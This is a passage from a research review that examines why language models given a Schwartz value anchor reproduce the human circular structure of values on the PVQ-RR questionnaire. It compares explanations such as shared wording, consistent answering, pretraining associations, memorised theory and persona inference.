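| Interpersonal conformity | making sure you never upset or annoy others | never to annoy anyone |
| Humility | being humble and avoiding public recognition | to be humble |

At least eight of the 19 anchors therefore repeat the key words of an item, and those for hedonism and personal security contain nearly the whole item. At least three more paraphrase an item. For example, the benevolence-caring anchor is about "helping and caring for the wellbeing of those who are close", and an item is about taking care of people one is close to.

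The overlap isn't surprising, because the anchors come from a scale that had to describe the same 19 values as the PVQ-RR. *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach* (Lee, Sneddon and colleagues, 2019), which Schwartz co-authored, used forced choices to test whether the values would also appear with a different method, since all the support for them came from the PVQ-RR. Taking the anchors from this scale changed the format of the phrases more than the vocabulary.

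Schwartz's definitions of the two power values confirm that the labels on their anchors are swapped, so anyone who compares the anchors with the items by label will underestimate the overlap for both values.

The same appendix gives three power-dominance items that don't look like those in the published questionnaire. PVQ-RR items are single sentences about what is important to someone, but one of these reads "He prefers taking charge of situations and making decisions." Another is about wanting recognition and admiration, which is closer to achievement. The sample items elsewhere in the appendix have the usual form, so it is unclear which versions of the power items the models received.

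Shared wording can explain why the anchored value scores high, because the anchor closely matches the items for that value. To explain the circle, an anchor's words must also match items for neighbouring values better than items for distant ones, and sometimes they do the opposite. The humility anchor mentions "public recognition", and an achievement item is about wanting people to "recognize" what one achieves. The nature anchor is about "protecting" the environment, and a face item is about wanting to "protect" one's public image. In both cases the two values are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. A model that only matched words would therefore raise achievement when asked to play a humble person. The published fall-off curve averages over all 19 anchors, so it can't rule out such a mistake for a single anchor, but these mistakes can't be common in the five models whose curve is close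 to a cosine.

### Evidence that models stay consistent

The best evidence for consistent answering comes from *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, by Hyland, Newsham and Prince. They gave the PVQ-RR to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, at temperature 1. In the first half of the study, their prompt named no value. They told the model that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style, and asked how well each statement reflected that style.

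Hyland and colleagues wanted to know whether the three items for a value give similar results, which psychologists measure with Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items it is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Alpha is 0 when the three items vary independently, because the variance of their total then equals the sum of their variances. It is 1 when the items always rise and fall together by the same amount, which makes the variance of the total three times that sum. The study's threshold for an acceptable alpha was 0.60, which requires an average correlation of about 0.33 between three items with equal variances. Schwartz reports that in people, alpha for the 19 values averages 0.72 and ranges from 0.48 to 0.84.

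The study compared five ways of presenting the items, with 300 complete questionnaires for each.

| Presentation | Values with alpha of at least 0.60 |
|---|---|
| Each item in a separate prompt, with no memory of the others | 0 of 19 |
| All items in one prompt, usual order | 16 of 19 |
| All items in one prompt, random order | 13 of 19 |
| One item after another in a conversation, usual order | 15 of 19 |
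| One item after another in a conversation, random order | 15 of 19 |

With separate prompts, alpha was between −0.14 and 0.13 for every value. Hyland and colleagues conclude that the model needs some context for "coherent value-based reasoning". But with this design, even a model with perfectly stable and coherent values would get an alpha near zero. Every questionnaire used identical prompts, so questionnaires differed only by chance in the choice of each token. Because each item was a separate request, chance affected each answer independently, and nothing linked the answers in a questionnaire except that the researchers had grouped them together.

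The result for a single prompt is more informative. Chance was again the only source of differences between questionnaires, yet the three tradition items reached an alpha of 0.95. If the model happened to choose a higher number for one, it usually chose higher numbers for the other two. Twelve of the 19 values had an alpha above 0.84, the top of the human range. In the conversation format, interpersonal conformity reached 0.98. An early answer chosen by chance evidently influences later ones, as consistent answering requires.

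The three values that missed the threshold in a single prompt, benevolence-dependability and two kinds of universalism, don't count against this. The model gave all three nearly the highest possible score every time, and alpha can't measure consistency when answers barely vary. For universalism-concern, the average was 5.00 with a standard deviation of 0.07, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 5.

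Hyland and colleagues attribute the lower reliability in random order to related items no longer being next to each other. That can't be the reason if they used the standard order, because the standard order already separates related items. Rozen and colleagues, for example, list the three power-dominance items as numbers 6, 29 and 41. Shuffling also didn't lower reliability for every value. Alpha fell from 0.75 to 0.39 for benevolence-caring but rose from 0.80 to 0.89 for power-resources. An item's score may depend partly on its position, which would add noise when positions change from one questionnaire to the next.

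Alphas could also be high because the model keeps giving numbers similar to those it started with. If it happens to begin with high numbers and continues giving them, scores on all 57 items rise together, which raises alpha for every value. The study doesn't report how different values correlated in this condition, so we can't tell whether the model was answering consistently about a particular value, such as tradition, or just repeating similar numbers.

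Rozen's data suggest that consistency within a value doesn't produce the circle by itself. Under the basic prompt at temperature 0.7, most of the variation between sessions is also due to chance. If consistent answering were enough, the resulting maps should have looked human, but in all six models they were much further from the human map than the anchored ones. Rozen and colleagues even report inconsistent answers to items for the same value under the basic prompt. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the models and temperatures differ from those in the GPT-4o-mini study and there was little variation to analyse. Still, it looks as though something in the prompt has to shift the answers along the circle before consistency can help.

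### Prompts for and against a value

The second half of Hyland's study used prompts much like value anchors. The model had to answer as "an individual who values" one of Schwartz's ten original values, "characterised by" three traits. Each value also had a reverse prompt, which described someone who does not value it and listed three contrasting traits. A neutral individual served as the control, bringing the total to 21 prompts. The model completed 300 questionnaires for each, always with all the items in one prompt.

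Each forward prompt raised the scores for its value compared with the neutral prompt, and each reverse prompt lowered them. Nearly all the scores were also on the expected side of the human median across 49 cultural groups. The exceptions were in security, where the model rated societal security lower than people do when playing someone who values security, and personal security higher when playing someone who doesn't.

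Many of the traits describe their values poorly, which makes this a useful test of shared wording. Hyland and colleagues supplemented Schwartz's own terms with words from WordNet, a database of English words linked by meaning, and used a program to select those closest to each value. For hedonism, the program selected "moral philosophy, ethical motive, sexual activity". The questionnaire's hedonism items, which are about having a good time and enjoying life's pleasures, share no words with these traits or with "hedonism", yet hedonism scores rose far above the neutral level. The conformity prompt used "conformance, conformism, civility", and the model gave higher scores to obeying laws and not annoying people.

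So the model doesn't need the same words in the prompt and the item, but it must have learnt at least that hedonism is about pleasure. A defender of the wording explanation can reply that the model matches meanings, but that explanation already relies on something the model learnt about value words in training.

Simple matching also has difficulty explaining the results of reverse prompts. "Does not value power" contains the word "power" just as the forward prompt does, but power scores went down. The contrasting traits probably contributed little to this drop, since for power they were "weakness, knowledge, fairy". The model must have processed the negation.

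One reverse prompt did have the crude effect one would expect if the model reacted to the tone of the words. It described someone who doesn't value achievement as "state, incapable, stupid", and nearly all the answers fell on the two lowest points of the scale. The model rated everything as unimportant, not just achievement, and Hyland and colleagues regard this prompt as a failure.

To see how values related to each other, they pooled all 6,300 questionnaires. Values from the same part of the circle correlated positively, while humility correlated negatively with power, and self-direction with both conformity and tradition. Some of this opposition was already in the prompts, which described a person who doesn't value self-direction as "dependant, subordinate". That comes close to describing a conformist. Calculating the correlations from the forward prompts alone would have been more informative,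 because those prompts don't mention the opposite value.

The study also used linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the dimensions that best separate the prompts by their answers. On the resulting map, the prompt for a person who doesn't value stimulation was near the prompts for people who value conformity, security and tradition. The traits in that prompt were "trait, fright, deed", which have almost nothing to do with any of those three values. Shared wording can therefore hardly explain the result, though the two kinds of prompt may be close partly because both lowered the scores for openness.

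### Asking one item at a time

Rozen and colleagues gave the two Llama models one item at a time, with earlier answers hidden, and the anchored maps hardly changed. If each answer depended on earlier ones, hiding them should have weakened the pattern.

Whether this counts against consistent answering depends on whether the earlier questions and answers stayed in the prompt. The paper doesn't state this. It describes only presenting the questions "in sequence" and asking for an answer to each as it appears. If the earlier answers did stay, the set-up was like Hyland's conversation format, in which GPT-4o-mini was about as consistent as with a single prompt, and the model could still use its earlier answers as a guide. The test would then not show how the model responds without them.

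Even if Rozen and colleagues asked each item in isolation, their result is consistent with Hyland's zero, because every request included the anchor. Suppose the model answers two items about nature in two sessions, one anchored on nature and one on power. Both items get a 6 in the first session and a 3 in the second. They correlate perfectly although the model never saw them together, because the same anchor influenced both. Hyland's isolated items had no such common influence, since the prompt never changed from one questionnaire to the next.

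In that case the anchor's effect would not require consistent answering, although consistent answering might strengthen it in the usual format. The formula for the fall-off curve also supports this conclusion, since it produces human-like correlations without one answer influencing another. A more direct test would keep all the items in one prompt and block the model's attention between them.

The results don't clearly show that losing the earlier answers does the most harm to prompts that say less about values. Such an effect would be expected, because these prompts give the model less information. The table gives the difference from the human map at temperature 0.7, so lower is better.

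| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, all at once | Llama 3.1 8B, one at a time | Llama 3.1 70B, all at once | Llama 3.1 70B, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value anchor | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Demographic | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Generated persona | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Names | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

Names became better in the small model and much worse in the large one, while generated personas did the reverse. There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. The paper says it found no significant differences between the two formats, but it reports significance tests only for the value rankings, not for the correlations. Also, for anchors, demographics and personas, the scores when items are asked one at a time match to two decimal places at temperatures 0.0 and 0.7 in both models. These six matches are surprising because only the higher temperature involves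 chance.

### Response biases

People who fill in questionnaires have habits that have little to do with the questions, such as agreeing with most statements. Language models have similar habits, which could in principle create patterns that look like values.

Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters every question in the older 40-item questionnaire ten times. GLM4-9B gave more than one answer to every question, Llama-3-8B to 77.5% of them and Qwen2.5-7B to 52.5%. Mistral-7B never changed an answer, but when the researchers made small changes to the prompts, only about 21% of its answers stayed the same. A model can thus give the same answer every time to the same prompt and still depend heavily on how a question is presented, which makes it more plausible that shared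 wording influences its answers.

The same study used 1,613 short scenarios in which the model had to choose between two conflicting values. Llama-3-8B tended to pick the second option. When Du and colleagues swapped the contents of the options, the model chose the same value only 33% of the time. When they changed the labels from numbers to letters, about 87% of its choices stayed the same, so the bias seems to come from an option's position.

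Small wording changes also affect scores on the PVQ-RR. Hyland and colleagues compared their gender-neutral items with the two gendered versions, which differed by only a pronoun or two per item. The female version significantly changed the scores for eight of the 19 values, and the male version for five. With 300 questionnaires per version, even small shifts are significant, so this is stronger evidence that wording has an effect than of how large the effect is.

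However, these biases do not explain the circle well. A model that always favors fives, or always gives low scores to the last items, does so under every anchor, so the bias becomes part of the default profile and doesn't affect the correlations. A preference for high numbers in only some sessions would make the circle harder to see. A model that tends to repeat its last number would link consecutive items, but the questionnaire's order mixes values from all parts of the circle, so those links would not reproduce it. To imitate the human pattern, a bias would have to change with the anchor and affect different values differently, which a response bias in the usual sense does not do.

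### Values that share no words with the anchor

Word matching has the most trouble explaining results for items that share no words with the prompt. "Protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution" shares no words with "have a good time" or "be wealthy", so word matching gives no reason to treat these two items differently. A cosine curve, however, puts wealth further below its usual level than hedonism, because hedonism is roughly a quarter of the way round the circle from universalism-nature and wealth is nearly opposite. In five of the six models, the average score does keep falling in the far half of the circle.

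Consistent answering might reach these values through a chain. The anchor raises items with similar words, those answers raise items that resemble them, and so on round the circle, with the effect weakening at each step. Scores would then decline with distance even where the anchor shares no words with an item. But they would drop steeply near the anchor and then level off in a long tail, which the curves that Rozen and colleagues describe as sinusoidal don't have. If each step passes on 70% of the effect, 17% is left after five steps and 4% after nine, so only about 13% of the total decline happens between the fifth and ninth steps. In the cosine example the figure is 46%, and a chain would reach only 33% even if each step passed on 90%.

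Shared wording also can't explain why Gemma 2 9B comes close to the human map when given only surnames, since names like "Ms. Garcia" share no wording with the questionnaire.

One can instead remove the shared words from the questionnaire. Song and colleagues rewrote all 40 items of the older version to describe behaviour without naming the value. For example, the item about listening to people who are different becomes a scene in which someone at a gathering sits next to a person with clashing views and asks questions. If anchored models still produced the circle with these items, they could hardly be relying on matching words.

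The wording explanation could still appeal to a broader kind of consistency, in which the model gives wealth a low score because a high one would clash with its earlier answers about nature. For the answers to clash, the model would have to have learnt from somewhere that caring for nature and wanting to be rich seldom go together, because the two don't contradict each other and some people do both.

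## Associations learned from pretraining text

A model could have learnt from its pretraining text that caring for nature and wanting to be rich seldom go together. It might have learnt this from ordinary writing, because people who write about one value also tend to express related values, and a model that learns to predict their writing learns these links. This would require a great deal of ordinary writing but no psychology. Alternatively, the model might have learnt Schwartz's theory and his questionnaires from the pretraining text, and apply them when a prompt names a value. A few thousand pages of psychology could be enough for this, even if values were unrelated in everything else people write.

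There is some evidence that values go together in what people write. The ratings of people's own conversations in *Value Faces* followed the circle, although the correlations were weak. *Value Portrait* (2025), which developed test items for language models, found that when an item was strongly linked to two values in the same direction, the two were usually close on the circle, like universalism and benevolence. According to *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025), culture and social influence also connect people's views on subjects as different as politics, ethics, science and sport, so someone who knows a few of a person's views can guess many of the others.

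### From co-occurrence to similarity

The process is easiest to follow in latent semantic analysis, an older technique that *Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) applied to questionnaires. The technique is based on the idea that words with similar meanings appear near similar words. The invented table below counts how often three words occur near four others.

| Word | volunteer | campaign | profit | bonus |
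|---|---|---|---|---|
| pollution | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| injustice | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| wealth | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

Each row is a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two rows measures how similar they are. The cosine is 0.97 for pollution and injustice, and 0.21 for pollution and wealth. Pollution and injustice have similar rows because they occur near the same words, even if no text mentions them together.

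The real technique uses a table of words and documents, gives less weight to common words, and compresses the table to far fewer dimensions, which forces words with similar contexts to have similar vectors. The vector for a sentence combines the vectors of its words. In one such space, "doctors operate on patients" and "physicians do surgery" have a similarity of 0.80 even though they share no words, while "the radius of spheres" and "the music of spheres" have a similarity of 0.01.

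A language model doesn't count anything, but learning to predict has a similar effect. When the model has read a text, it has a final vector h, and it gives each possible next token w the probability

p(w) = exp(h · u_w) / Σₖ exp(h · uₖ)

where u_w is a vector the model has learnt for that token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If people continue two texts in similar ways, the model needs similar probabilities after both, so training pushes the two final vectors towards each other in every respect that affects the output. Suppose that people who write about cleaning up rivers often go on to write about poverty, and rarely about their bonuses. A description of someone who cleans up rivers will then get a vector close to that of someone who campaigns against poverty.

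These associations can produce the fall-off curve. If a model raises its rating of each item in proportion to how similar the item is to the anchor, values close to the anchored one gain almost as much as the anchored value itself, and distant values gain little or nothing. The model still has to convert an association into a number from 1 to 6, a skill it may have learnt from forms and quizzes in its pretraining text or only in post-training.

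### Predicting survey answers from text

Arnulf and colleagues wanted to know how much of the pattern in survey answers follows from the wording of the questions. Someone who agrees that today is Monday will also agree that tomorrow is Tuesday, so a correlation between those two answers reveals nothing about people. The researchers suspected that much research on leadership and motivation reported correlations of this kind.

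The researchers applied latent semantic analysis to three collections of American business journalism, newspaper articles and press releases, totaling about 300 million words. A second algorithm calculated similarity from WordNet, the lexical database that Hyland and colleagues also used. They then examined how well the similarity of two questionnaire items predicted the correlation between people's answers to them.

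| Respondents (all in Norway) | Questionnaire | Variance in correlations explained by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1,649 employees of a financial company | Leadership | 79% |
| 255 employees of a research agency | Leadership, motivation and work | 53% |
| 981 employees of the armed forces | Leadership, motivation and work | 47% |
| 5,332 business students | Personality | 0.4% |

The first three results are strong for such a crude method, and the texts are unlikely to have included the questionnaires, so the study is strong evidence that ordinary writing contains information about how people answer surveys. The near-zero result for personality is a serious limit, but the researchers expected it because personality test developers deliberately choose varied items. The value questionnaire falls between these cases because its three items for each value are close paraphrases, but the circle depends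 on relations between different values.

The sources of the text also matter. Arnulf, Larsen and Martinsen (2018) found in *Semantic algorithms can detect how media language shapes survey responses* that business journalism best explained answers about leadership, press releases best explained answers about an organisation's results, and ordinary newspapers best explained the relations between motivation items. The values a model associates with each other could likewise depend on who wrote its training text.

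The theory behind this work covers only the relations between items, and *Culture Blind Leadership Research* states that the theory doesn't predict how high people score. If applied to value anchor prompts, the theory could therefore explain the value correlations but not the value ranking.

More recent work has replaced word counts with neural networks. In *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, Hommel and Arslan started with a model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They trained it further in two steps, first to give contradictory sentences a negative similarity, then to predict real correlations between questionnaire items from 29 public sources. The table shows how closely the model's predictions correlated with human data not used in training, before and after these two steps.

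| Test | Pairs | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items, mostly about personality | 87,153 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Scales made up of these items | 6,245 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| New items from several fields | 30,135 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Scales made up of the new items | 1,568 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The data for the last two rows come from 387 Americans who answered a questionnaire of up to 246 items, mostly after the researchers had published the model's predictions for the item pairs. Predictions were best for questions about work and worst for attitudes, where they correlated with the real values at only 0.34.

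The first version may still be right, even though a model trained only on general text did poorly and needed more than 70,000 examples of human correlations to do well. The tuned model also worked for items it had never seen, on subjects far from most of its examples. This is hard to explain unless its vectors already contained much of the relevant information before tuning. Tuning seems to have taught it which aspects of meaning matter for people's answers and which, such as the word "often", do not.

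In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave large chat models the answers of 816 people to a personality test and had the models answer nine other psychological scales as each of those people. The 2025 version reports that the resulting correlations between scales explained more than 89% of the variance in the human ones, substantially more than predictions from semantic similarity did. The models must therefore have used something beyond the questions' similarity in meaning. They may have used knowledge about people, but published articles also report correlations between many psychological scales, so some of these correlations may have been in their training text.

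### The text of the value questionnaire

*Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* applied the same idea to the PVQ-RR. The researchers passed each of the 57 items through models that turn text into vectors and averaged the vectors for its female and male versions. They then compared the items' vectors, without having any model answer a question or play a person.

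At first the method failed to produce the negative correlations that Schwartz's theory requires. All the items are short English sentences about what is important to somebody, so their vectors were all somewhat similar. The researchers removed what the items share by subtracting the questionnaire's average vector from each item's vector. The resulting similarities explained 55% of the variance in the relations between values in human data, and the map made from them aligned with the human one.

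The subtraction makes some negative similarities inevitable. If cᵢ is the vector of item i after subtraction, all the cᵢ add up to zero, and therefore

0 = ‖Σ cᵢ‖² = Σ ‖cᵢ‖² + Σ cᵢ · cⱼ

where the last sum runs over all pairs of different items. Since the squared lengths are positive, the products between different items must be negative on average. This would be true even of 57 sentences about varieties of cheese. For vectors of equal length, the average similarity would be −1/56, or about −0.02. As with centred scores, the existence of negative values shows nothing about conflict. The informative part is which pairs become negative, because subtraction doesn't determine that, and the pairs agree fairly well with human data.

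The text of the items is therefore enough to produce a rough version of the circle. This doesn't show that the circle comes from the way ordinary people write about their lives. Some of the similarity between items for neighbouring values comes from shared words, such as those about safety. The embedding models were also trained further to judge whether sentences are similar, and they may have seen the questionnaire or articles about it. Arnulf's study used newspaper text, which avoids these problems, but it included no questions about values.

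### Values in written text

Rozen and colleagues point out that earlier studies identified values in newspapers and on social media by counting value words, but didn't necessarily find the circle of relations between values that the theory predicts. They suggest this is because a text can present several sides of a dilemma, while a person tends to settle such conflicts over time and so ends up with more coherent values. For example, an article on surveillance may discuss freedom and security equally, although few of its readers care equally about both. Rozen and colleagues think language models may identify the relations more accurately than word counts can, because the models interpret words in context.

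*What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl, 2023) illustrates the problem. The researchers asked gpt-3.5-turbo, a model now long out of date, to elaborate five times on each of the 57 questionnaire items, each short definition of the 19 values, and each value's bare name. They then counted how many words in each reply appeared in a dictionary of 1,068 value words, which other researchers had compiled from texts by more than 180,000 people.

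The model always used the dictionary's words for a value most often in the text prompted by that value's questionnaire items. The relations between values were less convincing. Fischer and colleagues compared the map of the word counts with Schwartz's circle, using a coefficient for which 0.85 usually counts as good agreement. The first dimension reached 0.83 to 0.92, depending on the kind of prompt, but the second reached only 0.41 to 0.53. Universalism ended up beside conformity and security, and self-direction and hedonism swapped places.

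The misplacement of universalism may be due to the dictionary, which lists "society" and "social" as universalism words. These were among the most common words in the replies to definitions and names, and a paragraph about obeying rules would almost have to include them. When the prompt was only the name of interpersonal conformity, the reply contained more universalism words than conformity words, though a reader could easily tell that the text wasn't about tolerance or justice.

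Fischer and colleagues also applied the dictionary to the questionnaire items and didn't find the circle there, so the model can't simply have carried it over from the prompt's words. Bare value names worked about as well as full items. They concluded that one might understand values as "a linguistic probability association of specific words", which is close to the first version of the pretraining explanation. But their model was explaining values rather than answering as someone who holds one. An explanation of conformity can mention independence as a contrast, while a conformist would rate independence low on a questionnaire. The study therefore provides little evidence about how even the same model would have answered when given an anchor.

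### The problem of opposites

Words with opposite meanings can appear in similar contexts. People use "hot" and "cold" in much the same sentences, and likewise "generous" and "greedy". A method that relies on context alone may put such words close together when they should be far apart.

This problem appears throughout the research on survey items. Arnulf and colleagues report that their algorithms gave "It is raining" and "It is not raining" a very high similarity. In their leadership survey, an item about a manager being unapproachable correlated at −0.42 with an item about the same manager using appropriate methods, but the text similarity was between 0.38 and 0.75. The researchers therefore decided in advance, from leadership theory and common sense, which pairs should count as negative. They were right about 255 of the 264 negative pairs, but this means that some of the 79% in the first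 row of their results comes from their own knowledge rather than from the newspaper text.

Hommel and Arslan found the same thing in a modern model. Before tuning, "I am the life of the party" had a similarity of 0.32 with "I make friends easily" and 0.35 with "I keep in the background". These scores reflected that all three items are about sociability, but not which end of the scale each one describes. The first step of the tuning therefore used about 570,000 sentence pairs labelled for contradictions.

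However, the values that Schwartz places opposite each other aren't opposites of this kind. "Protect nature" and "be wealthy", for example, don't contradict each other and aren't even about the same thing. In *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (2018), Coelho, Hanel and colleagues had people in Britain and Brazil compare values by meaning rather than by importance. In the first of seven studies, 109 students rated the similarity of every pair of 16 values from 0 to 100. Other participants sorted values into piles or arranged them in space. Across nine samples with 1,086 participants, the resulting maps of similarity broadly agreed with Schwartz's circle. Most people evidently see opposing values as less alike than unrelated ones.

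A model that had learnt only similarity of meaning could therefore get the circular map right, and possibly the declining curve too. It would be worse at predicting what individuals care about. Coelho and colleagues cite the response-time study by Pakizeh and colleagues, in which the similarity students saw between two values correlated at only −0.26 with the difference in how important they found them, or about 7% of the variance. People can also connect opposing values through experience, for example when a doctor earns money by saving lives.

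Similarity alone also wouldn't make a model rate an opposing value lower than usual. A nature anchor would leave raw scores for wealth, on a scale from 0 to 100, about where they were. For those scores to drop, the model would have to have learnt that people who love nature tend to reject wealth.

Text can contain that information, but finding it requires considering what writers endorse, not just what they mention. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 writers.

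| | Nature | Wealth | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers who mention it | 300 | 300 | 150 | 90 |
| Writers who consider it important | 200 | 200 | 20 | 40 |

Many writers mention both subjects because they discuss whether economic growth harms the environment, so the words occur together more often than chance would predict. Far fewer writers consider both important. A word count captures only how often the subjects are mentioned together, which would suggest that the two values are compatible. Next-word prediction can also use what each writer considers important. After an author has spent several paragraphs on their love of forests, admiration for luxury cars is a less likely continuation, and a model that takes this into account makes fewer errors. This is a concrete example of Rozen's suggestion about context.

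One can design a query that gets closer to the second row. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* gave a language model sentences in which friends describe somebody's personality with one adjective, such as "condescending", beside a blank. The vector at the blank reflects which other words fit the same person, not just which words have the same meaning. Analyzing these vectors for many adjectives produced factors resembling the five that psychologists find in people's ratings, but two of them, neuroticism and openness, appeared only weakly and inconsistently. The same method would work with values, using descriptions of people who care about one thing and a blank for what else they care about.

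Models that answer questionnaires also handle negation much better than the older methods do, as GPT-4o-mini's answers to Hyland's reverse prompts showed. The model had learnt more than which words occur together. But its post-training may have contributed to this ability, so the result doesn't show that pretraining is enough to produce it.

### Memorised theory and questionnaires

The second version of the explanation assumes that models saw Schwartz's theory and scales in their pretraining text. This is plausible because the theory has been in print since 1992, thousands of articles use it, and the scales are available online in many languages. Hommel and Arslan write that OpenAI's models have "presumably" seen items from existing questionnaires together in online studies and public collections, and that this could make results look better for known items than for new ones.

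One way to test whether a model has memorised the PVQ-RR is to give it the beginning of an item and check whether it completes the rest word for word. The items are so short and formulaic that a model could guess some of them, so the test needs a comparison with new items in the same style. Item order is a better test. The meaning of one item doesn't reveal which of the other 56 comes next, so a model that continues the list correctly has almost certainly seen it. Correctly identifying the value each item measures is weak evidence of memorisation, because a model that understands "It is important to her to have a good time" can work out that it is about hedonism without having seen the questionnaire.

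Even if a model could recite the theory perfectly, that wouldn't show that it uses the theory when it answers. To apply the theory, it would have to recognise the anchor as one of the 19 values, match each item to a value, look up how far apart the two are and convert the distance into a rating. In the original experiment, it would have had to do this without writing down intermediate steps. This is possible, since models routinely combine several facts to produce a single token, but it is more elaborate than following associations.

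The models clearly didn't copy the published human averages, since GPT-4 ranked benevolence-caring near the bottom under the basic prompt, and models prompted with a named value rated tolerance higher than people do. This counts against memorization as the source of the default profile, but the circular structure of the values could still come from memorization.

A better test would use anchors from outside the theory, such as "being punctual", "keeping a tidy house" and "finishing every book you start". People care about these things, but they are not among the 19 values. If such anchors produced no orderly pattern while Schwartz's own values did, this would suggest that the model relies on the theory. If they raised a group of neighbouring values and lowered the opposing ones, the model could not have simply reproduced the pattern from text about the theory. Researchers would then ask people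 how much they care about punctuality, have them fill in the PVQ-RR, and check whether the model's pattern matches theirs.

Rozen's experiment may already include one anchor of this kind, the extra phrase about animal welfare. The phrase was probably used, because 300 sessions divide evenly among 20 anchors but not among 19. The paper doesn't report how it affected the scores. It would be a weak test at best, since the phrase comes from a published value scale and is close in meaning to protecting nature.

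A good result with new anchors wouldn't rule out that the model is applying Schwartz's theory, because it might classify punctuality as a form of conformity and work from his circle. Separating the two versions requires cases where the theory and the data from people disagree. The textbook circle shows values in a neat order with regular spacing, but real people's values are unevenly spaced and sometimes out of place. A model that had learnt from people's writing should reproduce some of these irregularities, while one that applied the textbook should produce a more regular circle than people do. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* finds a circle in the value directions inside a model, but this can't distinguish the two versions because both predict it.

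### Tracing answers to documents

The most direct approach would be to find the documents from which the model learned its answers, but this requires the pretraining corpus, which most developers keep secret. Meta and Google published the parameters of the Llama and Gemma models that Rozen and colleagues tested, but not the training text. Fischer and colleagues wrote in 2023 that without such information about ChatGPT, it was impossible to reach clear conclusions about where its values come from. Researchers would first have to repeat the anchor experiment on a model whose corpus is public, such as one of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models.

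The simplest method with an open corpus is to search it for questionnaire items, articles that name Schwartz, and passages in which the same author discusses two values. Researchers could use those passages to test the premise of the first version directly, by having a classifier rate the values that each author endorses and comparing the correlations with Schwartz's circle. But a search shows only what the model could have learnt, so finding the PVQ-RR in the corpus doesn't prove that the model relies on it. A search for the questionnaire can also miss paraphrases, translations or summaries of the theory.

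Training-data attribution tries to measure the effect of individual documents. A common method, influence functions, estimates how an output would change if one document had counted slightly more in training. Let f be the output of interest, θ the model's parameters and L(z) its prediction error on document z. Increasing the weight of z by a small amount ε changes f by approximately

Δf ≈ −ε ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

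The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the parameters affect the error on the document, and ∇f measures how they affect the output. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training error, and its inverse corrects for some parameters being easier to move than others. H is far too large to calculate for a model with billions of parameters, so researchers use approximations.

If f were the probability of giving wealth a 2 under a nature anchor, the top documents might be forms with numbered answers, from which a model learns how to fill in questionnaires. A better choice would be the change in that probability when the anchor is added. One could then compare the total influence of documents that mention Schwartz's theory with that of ordinary essays, forum posts and biographies. If a small number of psychology texts had a large share of the influence, that would favour memorised theory over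 learnt associations, which would spread the influence thinly over millions of texts.

Such a result would still only estimate the effect of small changes in the documents' weight, and removing thousands of documents at once could have a quite different effect. The method also tends to be least reliable in the case the first version describes, because a tiny contribution from each of a million documents is hard to distinguish from error. Nor can it show how the model uses what it has learnt. If biographies turned out to be influential, the model could have learnt links between values from them, or knowledge of kinds of people. And if the calculation covers only pretraining documents, it misses whatever the model learnt later from example dialogues and preference judgements.

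Retraining a model without the documents in question avoids the approximation. A research group could remove every text that mentions Schwartz, his questionnaires or closely related theories, train one small model on what remains and another on the full corpus, and give both the same anchors. If only the model trained on the full corpus produced the circle, the removed texts would be necessary for it. If the other model produced it too, ordinary writing would be sufficient, although the model trained on the full corpus might still rely on the theory.

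## Inferring a kind of person from the named value

Pretraining text could link the anchored value to the others directly, through associations or through Schwartz's theory. According to the persona account, the model instead links them by inferring what kind of person is speaking. Its supporters argue that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, or personas, because it has to predict text by a great many people. On this view, a value anchor prompt is evidence about which kind is speaking. If the prompt describes someone ambitious, the model shifts towards imitating the kind of person who usually fits that description, and rates power and kindness as that person would.

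### Where the idea comes from

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, claimed that a model predicting the next word sometimes infers a rough and partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that this representation then influences what the model writes. Suppose a writer begins to argue that rutabagas are sentient. Few people have ever written this, so to continue the text plausibly, a model has to infer what else the writer would believe.

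Andreas illustrated the claims with an invented encyclopedia in which each article has one author. A third of the authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and the rest believe both, even where the two sets contradict each other. He trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no information about who wrote them. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network in the average state for articles by the first type of author, it produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

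The network as a whole has no coherent beliefs, because the articles it was trained on contradict each other, but it can imitate an author whose beliefs are coherent. Similarly, one model's answers across 300 anchored sessions don't express a single set of values, but the answers within each session look like one person's.

Real authors don't fall into three types, so Andreas also reviewed work on real models. One example used questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave information about the test questions, so a description of the speaker changed answers on subjects it didn't mention, as a value anchor prompt does.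 But the Professor Smith prompt also described a wish to answer truthfully, so the professor persona may not have caused the improvement.

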